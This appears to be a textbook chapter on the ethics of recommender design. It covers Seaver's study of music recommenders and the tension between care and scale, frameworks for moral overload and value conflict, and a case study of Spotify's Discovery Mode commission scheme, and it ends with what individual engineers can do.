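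## Acting well when the conflict remains

A ranking change can pass every test and still leave somebody worse off. When a user's feed shows more tutorials and fewer arguments, writers who argue well lose readers along with those who only provoke. More data can help the team count the lost readers, but not decide whether it owes those writers anything. The engineer who notices the problem may also have no authority to fix it.

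People who build music recommenders often work with this conflict unresolved. *Care and Scale* (Seaver, 2021) draws on several years of fieldwork at their conferences and inside one of their companies. Most of them told Seaver, an anthropologist at Tufts University, that they cared deeply about music and wanted to support musicians and listeners. Critics called their software careless and inhuman, and the developers wanted to prove them wrong without reducing its scale.

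### The Yams and The Echo Nest

In late 2015 Seaver filled in an online form for The Yams, a Brooklyn company that recommended music by text message and promised "an actual, knowledgeable human". So many people had signed up that his playlist took an extra week. Someone called David chose twenty songs and wrote 250 words about the artists. He explained that a feeling connected the songs, rather than a tempo or rhythm.

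Ben Fields, a computer scientist who wrote his doctorate on automatic playlists, joked about the delay, saying nobody could have guessed "that human intervention doesn't scale". The Yams replied online that it wasn't trying to scale. A few years later, The Yams had closed its playlist service, and when Seaver texted it, a chatbot answered.

A simple calculation supports Fields. Spotify had more than 356 million users in 2021. If a playlist takes half an hour to make, making one a year for each user would take about 99,000 people working full time. Many people in the industry and many of its critics conclude that care and scale are opposites.

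Brian Whitman rejected that conclusion. In 2005 he co-founded The Echo Nest, which came to supply data and recommendations to most music streaming companies in the United States before Spotify bought it in 2014. Interviewers kept asking him to choose a side in what he called "that man-versus-machine garbage". Around 2012 he began showing audiences a diagram with care on one axis and scale on the other.

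| | Small scale | Large scale |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Editors who choose by hand | Empty, for The Echo Nest |
| Careless | Collaborative filtering | Automatic analysis of sound alone |

Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar histories have played. It is the oldest and most popular recommendation technique, but Whitman put it in the worst corner of his diagram because it can't recommend a song that nobody has played or help a user who has just joined. The diagram was partly a sales pitch, since founders often draw such charts for investors and put their own company in the best corner. But it separated two complaints that critics had merged, that a system is large and that nobody checks what it does.

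### Decorrelation

Seaver calls this move decorrelation. It means treating two values thought to be opposed as independent, so that both can be pursued. The word comes from the mathematics of recommenders, which represent each song and user as a vector, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how far they point the same way. If care and scale were arrows of equal length, then:

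change in care = cosine of the angle × step towards scale

When the arrows for scale and care point in opposite directions, the cosine of the angle between them is −1, and each step towards scale takes a company a full step away from care. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5, so each step takes it half a step away. At a right angle the cosine is 0, so the company can grow without becoming less careful.

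In a 2011 lecture to researchers who use computers to analyse music, the musicologist David Huron proposed a moral theory about conflicting values. People usually compromise between such values, but Huron argued that engineering exists to make the compromise unnecessary. His example was contraception, which let people have sex without the prospect of children. He described sex and having children as vectors that had pointed the same way until contraception made them almost orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. He concluded that "a utopian world is one where all value vectors are orthogonal".

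Seaver points out that neither Huron's arrows nor Whitman's axes were based on data. Some people object to contraception because they think sex and procreation belong together, so a technology that separates two values can violate a third. Huron had appealed to moral philosophers, but he couldn't recall any when Seaver later asked which ones.

In practice, two independent values can still compete for the same money. An engineer who spends an hour checking recommendations can't spend it finding new users, even if care and growth don't inherently conflict. Whitman's diagram shows that a large, careful recommender is conceivable, but not that The Echo Nest had built one or that anyone could afford to.

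Anthropologists also call Whitman's position a double bind, a situation in which a person faces two demands, can't meet both and can't walk away. Kim and Mike Fortun, whom Seaver cites, hold that nobody can resolve a double bind and that ethics consists of the repeated judgements people make inside it. Seaver thinks that people can sometimes loosen one by changing what the demands mean, and that Whitman did this with the word "care".

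### Gardening the data

At a company Seaver calls Whisper, a woman he calls Ellie ran the team that checked quality. Her staff, mostly interns, watched artists' popularity scores for sudden jumps that might be errors. They also ran artists through new algorithms to see whether the results made sense, and sent her the puzzling cases. They had no objective measure of whether a playlist was good, so they relied on a broad, sometimes shallow knowledge of many kinds of music. Ellie called herself a "data gardener" and found the work meditative.

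Whitman meant much the same thing by care. He described it as a layer of editing and "sanity checks" on top of the system's output, so that users never saw anything bad just because the computer had picked it.

This kind of care can reach more people as the company grows. Suppose a wrong label puts a heavy metal band into 100,000 people's lullaby playlists. Ellie can improve all of them by correcting one record in a central database, whereas David's work at The Yams reached one listener. Her work reached more people because she was at the centre of a system and he was at its edge, not necessarily because she cared more about music.

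But the new meaning leaves out musicians. Critics of streaming, such as the journalist Liz Pelly, argue that it damages musicians' livelihoods and creative work, and a tidy database doesn't address that. Whitman believed that care for data would eventually be useful to musicians. He had a point, because a mislabeled song may never reach the people who would like it. But the recommender team had no control over the company's dealings with artists, which another department handled. Seaver compares this with studies of hospitals in which attention to patients' data displaced attention to the patients.

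The work also ranked low in the hierarchy. Ellie's male colleagues who looked after data infrastructure called themselves plumbers. In an interview with Gupta in *The Tensions of Tech*, Seaver advised that when a company praises care, people should look at who is doing it.

### When no design meets every duty

The Delft University of Technology philosophers van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012) share Huron's hope that engineering can dissolve moral conflicts, but they pay more attention to what remains when it doesn't. *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* uses the economist Timur Kuran's definition of moral overload. A designer lists the feasible options, sets a minimum for each value, and removes every option that falls short on any of them. If no options are left, she is morally overloaded.

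Suppose a music service believes that listeners should like at least 60% of its recommendations, and that at least 20% should go to little-known artists. It has three designs.

| Design | Recommendations listeners like | Recommendations of little-known artists |
|---|---|---|
| Copy similar listeners | 70% | 5% |
| Add some new artists | 64% | 12% |
| Add many new artists | 55% | 25% |

No design meets both minimums. The service may reasonably choose the second, but it will be eight percentage points short of what it thought it owed new artists. Philosophers call the unmet duty a moral residue, and it explains why someone can feel guilty about a justified choice.

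Van den Hoven and colleagues think the guilt is useful, because it gives people a reason to change the situation. They adopt a principle from the philosopher Ruth Marcus, which says that we ought to arrange matters so that, if we ought to do A and ought to do B, we can do both. In symbols:

O(OA & OB → M(A & B))

O stands for "it ought to be that" and M for "it is possible that". Under the principle, people may not always be able to meet all their duties, but they have a further duty to make this possible. Technology is one way of doing so. A parent who owes the neighbours a visit and has to watch a sleeping baby can do both with a baby monitor. The music service might build a model that analyses the sound of songs nobody has played yet and matches them to listeners. If the new design scored 62% and 21%, it would pass both tests.

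*Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do*, from the Delft Design for Values Institute, states the optimistic view in its strongest form, that conflicts arise only between the practices in which people pursue their values. This is close to Huron's utopia. Van den Hoven and colleagues are more cautious. They count an innovation as moral progress if it improves every value at stake, and they warn against the "technological fix", which solves the part of a problem that technology can solve and ignores the rest. World hunger, for instance, may depend less on how much food farmers can grow than on who owns land and earns money. Similarly, a better recommender can introduce listeners to a new band without changing how much the band earns from each stream.

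### Honest methods and hidden losses

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) sorts the ways of handling conflicting values into four types: putting them on a common scale and optimising, setting thresholds, redefining the values, and innovating. None of them makes the choice automatic, so designers also need judgement. All four can be used honestly, but they can also hide a loss.

| Method | Honest when | Hides a loss when |
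|---|---|---|
| Trading off | The same people gain and lose, or the losers accept the exchange | A good total conceals that one group pays for another's gain |
| Thresholds | The minimum comes from a duty that existed before the project | The team sets the minimum just below the design it already wants |
| Redefining a value | The new meaning keeps what made the value important | The new meaning is merely easier to satisfy |
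| Innovation | Tests show that the new design improves every value at stake | The promise of a future design excuses present harm |
| Judgement | The designer gives reasons that others can challenge | "It's complicated" covers a personal or commercial preference |

A trade-off assumes that enough of one value can make up for a loss of another. That is often true, but no sum of money makes up for losing a close friend. Designers may also find no common scale for comparing two feeds. *Parity and the resolution of value conflicts in design* proposes that such options can be "on a par". Neither is better, but they aren't equal, because a small improvement to one wouldn't make it better than the other. A designer who reaches this point hasn't made a mistake and may choose either feed, but she shouldn't then say that a ranking score proved her right.

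Refrigerators are a good example of honest redefinition. In the 1990s manufacturers had to replace a coolant that damaged the ozone layer. At first they took "safe" to mean that the coolant couldn't burn, which ruled out some of the coolants that contributed least to global warming. Greenpeace then persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable one. Safety came to mean a low risk that the whole refrigerator would explode, and the new machines met that standard. This kept the point of the old meaning, since people had wanted safe refrigerators to avoid explosions. Music companies, by contrast, redefined care as checking data, which kept what listeners wanted from it but dropped much of what musicians wanted.

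Van den Hoven and colleagues also take from Kuran a list of ways people make overload bearable. Several closely fit the engineers in Seaver's fieldwork, though Seaver doesn't use Kuran's terms. One is *compensation*, which means falling short in one case and doing more than duty requires in the next. Seaver told Gupta that many of the engineers who had ended up at large streaming services were "quite conflicted" and rededicated themselves to products that help less popular artists, like Spotify's Fresh Finds. This does good, but the artists who benefit may not be the ones the main product harmed.

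*Rationalisation* means persuading oneself that there was never a conflict. Someone who feels she should take the train for the environment, but finds the car more comfortable, may decide that the train is more comfortable because she can read on it. Her rationalisation led to the better choice, but an engineer who decides that clean data is all a musician needs has rationalised doing nothing.

Some conflicts are also less inevitable than they look. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* warns against false dilemmas that arise from market failures and private interests, and gives the example of surveillance systems that companies sold as the only answer to the crisis. A designer told that she must choose between care and scale should ask whether the choice comes from the number of listeners or from the profit the company hopes to make on each one.

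### What critics say, and what designers reply

Another of Kuran's strategies is *compartmentalisation*, in which different values govern different parts of life. Companies do this by assigning different values to different departments. Whitman spoke of "care people" and "scale people" at The Echo Nest, and many technology companies have separate teams for ethics or for "trust and safety". Seaver, citing work by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd on ethics in Silicon Valley, writes that these teams commonly lack resources and usually lose when their goals conflict with growth. He adds that Google fired two prominent AI ethicists over a paper on problems with the kind of large AI model it builds.

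Treating care as a separate goal with its own staff helps explain why objections fail: those staff can ask how to grow carefully, but nobody's job includes asking whether to grow. The evidence that objections usually fail is limited, because those that succeed quietly rarely become news stories. Designers can also reply that a specialist team has time and skills that a busy engineer lacks. The team's influence depends largely on whether it can stop a launch. Editors at the BBC have some power to do so, because a recommender goes live only after their scores have stayed above a threshold for weeks.

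A different criticism concerns what recommenders do to listeners. Seaver has elsewhere compared these systems to animal traps, which work because the trapper has studied the animal's habits and the animal walks in by itself. If the comparison holds, Maria's choice to play each song doesn't prove that the system serves her, since it uses her choices to keep her listening. Kleinberg and colleagues describe something similar in the second half of a session, when the user has had enough but keeps going.

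Designers can defend studying users' habits by saying that every good bookseller does the same. That defense is stronger when someone asks for an hour of quiet piano music and gets it than when the system keeps people past the point where they wanted to stop and the company gains by it. A team can test for the second case by suggesting breaks. A designer whose bonus depends on session length shouldn't be the only person to interpret the result.

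The most radical critics blame scale itself. The anthropologist Anna Tsing traces the modern pursuit of scale to Caribbean sugar plantations, which could expand without changing their design because they replaced farmers' care for their crops with the forced labour of enslaved people. Seaver describes a much milder form of hidden labour in software companies, which look small and efficient partly because the people who label data and moderate posts are employed elsewhere. Scale also means that even rare mistakes affect many people. A recommender that badly misjudges one user in a thousand will fail 356,000 people on a service with 356 million users.

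One reply is that a small service also fails the people it never reaches. The Yams did nothing for most listeners or musicians. Another is that large systems contain plenty of human judgement. One engineer told Seaver that a recommender built on users' own choices was "human all the way down". Some investors now advise founders to do work that can't scale, as Airbnb's founders did when they visited hosts one by one in the early days. But these investors recommend personal attention as a way to grow, which does little for the moderators outside the company.

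Designers also argue that only software can protect a catalogue this large. *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was also filtering 50 million more tracks out of its recommendations. A small team of editors could not review that many. Still, about 580 people could listen to half a minute of each of those 125 million tracks in a year, though it would take more people if they also had to check the legitimate songs. A company of Spotify's size could pay them, but it could not pay 99,000 playlist makers. Designers who say that human care "can't scale" sometimes mean that it is impossible and sometimes that it costs more than the company wants to spend. Seaver told Gupta that the limits faced by the engineers he studied were often framed in terms of profit.

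### Discovery Mode

Spotify's *Discovery Mode* involves most of these conflicts. An artist or label marks a song as a priority, and Spotify adds this signal to the algorithms behind some personalised listening. The song becomes more likely to appear, though Spotify doesn't guarantee it. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts*, the scheme applies only to Radio, Autoplay and the Mixes Spotify makes for each user. In return, Spotify takes a 30% commission on the song's recording royalties from streams in those places, but none from streams elsewhere.

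An artist who accepts earns 70% as much per stream there, so she needs about 1.43 times as many streams (1 ÷ 0.7) to earn the same amount. Whether accepting is a good deal depends on what other artists do. In an invented example, two artists share 200 streams, each worth one unit of royalties. If only one accepts, she gets 150 of them. The table gives one artist's earnings.

| | The other stays out | The other joins |
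|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 100 | 50 |
| She joins | 105 | 70 |

Each artist earns more by joining, whether or not the other does. If both join, each still gets 100 streams but earns 70, and Spotify keeps the remaining 60. The scheme can therefore be voluntary and still leave every artist worse off. The example assumes that promotion only moves streams from one artist to another. If new listeners go on to play an artist's other songs, which carry no commission, joining could be worthwhile even when everyone does it.

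Spotify says this happens, and estimates from its statistical modelling that artists see on average 50% more saves, 44% more additions to users' playlists and 37% more follows in their first month. These gains are hard to judge because Spotify advises artists to switch the tool on when a song is already going viral, so some of the growth might have come anyway, and the company doesn't explain how its model allows for that. The average also covers only artists who took part, so it doesn't measure what happened to those who didn't.

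Spotify defends the tool by saying that artists can switch it on or off and pay nothing upfront, which helps those without a marketing budget. It also says listeners keep some influence, because it takes note when they don't engage with a promoted song. According to Noise11's *Spotify Finds Itself At The Centre Of Payola And Fake Stream Storm*, the company adds that the tool doesn't buy plays, doesn't affect editorial playlists, and is disclosed in the app and on its website. Executives of independent distributors such as DistroKid and TuneCore have praised the tool.

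Spotify calls the tool "universal" and open to artists at any stage of their career, but the distributor Proton lists a minimum of 25,000 monthly listeners among the rules, so many of the musicians who most need help can't use it. The freedom to opt out also means less if artists depend on the platform. Young (2026), in *The Spotify Paradox*, treats the band Sylvan Esso's reluctant return as a sign that Spotify is becoming impossible to leave.

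In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued, calling Discovery Mode "modern payola", after the old practice of paying for airplay. She said Spotify had promised her personalised music and given her mainstream songs that labels had boosted by accepting lower royalties. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices* reports the company's answer, which was that she had misunderstood the tool and named playlists, such as Discover Weekly, that don't use it. On 30 April 2026 a judge sent her claim to private arbitration and dismissed the class action (Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* gives the reasons). The decision turned on terms of use she had accepted, and left open whether the comparison with payola is fair. By June a law firm was looking for more users with similar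 claims, in an advertisement headed *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?*

Suppose a designer at Spotify had to assess the tool with van de Poel's methods. To make a trade-off, she would add up listeners' enjoyment, artists' exposure and the commission, and the total might well be positive. But the total would not show that artists who stay out lose streams, so she should report the effect on each group separately.

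Spotify could protect listeners by barring a promoted song from replacing another if the listener is more than two percentage points less likely to finish the promoted one. A promoted song with a 57% chance of being finished, for example, could not replace one with a 60% chance. This rule wouldn't protect artists who stay out of the promotion program. They would need a separate rule, such as a cap on the share of promoted songs.

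Spotify argues that personalised recommendations should also reflect what artists think is important about their music. This redefinition is reasonable, but a listener who sees a playlist labelled as made for her would probably not guess that some songs are there partly because someone accepted less money. Most people would want to know if a friend who recommended a band was earning a commission. The redefinition would be honest if Spotify marked promoted songs where people hear them, which is much stronger disclosure than a sentence on a website.

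Spotify says nobody knows better than the artist which song matters most to her. That is a reason for Discovery Mode to collect this information, but not to charge for it. The company could instead let every artist prioritize one song at a time for free. Musicians with few listeners could take part, and the limit would keep the signal meaningful, since an artist who could mark every song would not have to choose which mattered most. Spotify would lose the commission, and a designer who proposed this would learn from the company's response how much of the case for Discovery Mode depended on that revenue.

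Based on the public evidence, the artist's signal is easier to defend than the price. Spotify doesn't publish the size of the boost or its effect on artists who stay out, and both are needed to judge the whole scheme fairly.

### What one employee can do

The designer in this example couldn't make most of those changes herself, because she works on the ranking and somebody else sets the royalty terms. Yet van den Hoven and colleagues hold that engineers have a professional duty to enable others, such as users and clients, to do what they ought to do. Radcliffe (2011), in *Training Ethical Decision Makers*, adds that people often fail to notice that a decision is an ethical one. Executives at the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone, for example, were slow to recall defective tyres because they saw the growing number of claims as a financial matter. Radcliffe recommends asking who has a stake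 in a decision and what the decision maker owes them, and rejects the idea that anything legal and within company policy is ethical.

For the designer, acting well starts with writing down what is lost and who loses it. A specific statement such as "Artists who stay out lose 4% of their Radio streams" gives her colleagues something to dispute, while "some negative impact on the ecosystem" is too vague. If nobody knows the figure, she can ask for a test to measure it. The record should also include who disagreed and what result would reopen the question. The BBC's log of editorial decisions partly serves this purpose, and a similar record would stop a company from later claiming that nobody had foreseen the harm.

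Next, the designer needs to hear from the people affected. Van de Poel distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect ones, who are affected without using it, and warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of whoever is powerful. The executives who praise Discovery Mode run large distributors. A musician with 3,000 monthly listeners can't use the tool and may lose streams to those who can, but nobody has a commercial reason to ask for her opinion. The designer also shouldn't adopt whatever each group says it wants. Van de Poel asks for the reasons behind the demands, which gives some protection to quiet groups whose case is better than that of louder ones.

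If she still thinks the design is wrong, she should object, and a specific objection is harder to dismiss than a general one. Her manager can more easily agree to "Label the promoted songs for 5% of listeners and see whether they mind" than to "this is payola". Colleagues who object together are also harder to dismiss than one person, but they can still fail, as the Google case suggests. The Facebook employees who wanted to keep the "nicer news feed" after the 2020 election didn't get their way either.

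Studies of technology workers suggest how narrow an engineer's choices can be. The practitioners whom Chen and colleagues interviewed in China relied on click and purchase rates to make the final decision on a new model, whatever else they cared about. Seaver told Gupta that by the time of his fieldwork, people saw streaming from a huge catalogue as the natural end point of music distribution, so its economics had become "kind of unthinkable". He also acknowledged that he had talked mainly to engineers and research scientists, and others in these companies may think differently. His study doesn't count how often an objection changed a product.

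A designer should refuse a task that would make her herself deceive or seriously harm someone, for example by writing a label she knows is false. In milder cases, it is harder to tell whether refusing is right. Van den Hoven and colleagues note that escaping a dilemma can be a way of neglecting one's responsibilities, and musicians gain nothing if an engineer resigns and her replacement doesn't share her concerns. But "someone worse would do it" would excuse almost any job, so that argument alone doesn't justify staying. She might reasonably stay while her objections still change something, and decide in advance what would show that they no longer do.

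Some disclosure is part of ordinary good design, such as telling users why a song is in their playlist, and a designer can argue for it at any meeting. Taking internal documents to a regulator or a newspaper is a last resort, because it can end a career and expose other people's private information. It is easier to justify when the harm is serious, the documents show that the company knew about it, and internal objections have failed. Leaked documents are largely why outsiders know how heavily Facebook once weighted angry reactions.

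People's responsibility should depend on what they can change. An intern who checks data for a few months can report what she sees, but it would be unfair to ask her to risk her job over a royalty scheme. A senior engineer can insist on a test. The executives who set the commission and decide where care teams sit in the company can remove the conflict, so they have the least excuse for calling it an unavoidable result of scale.
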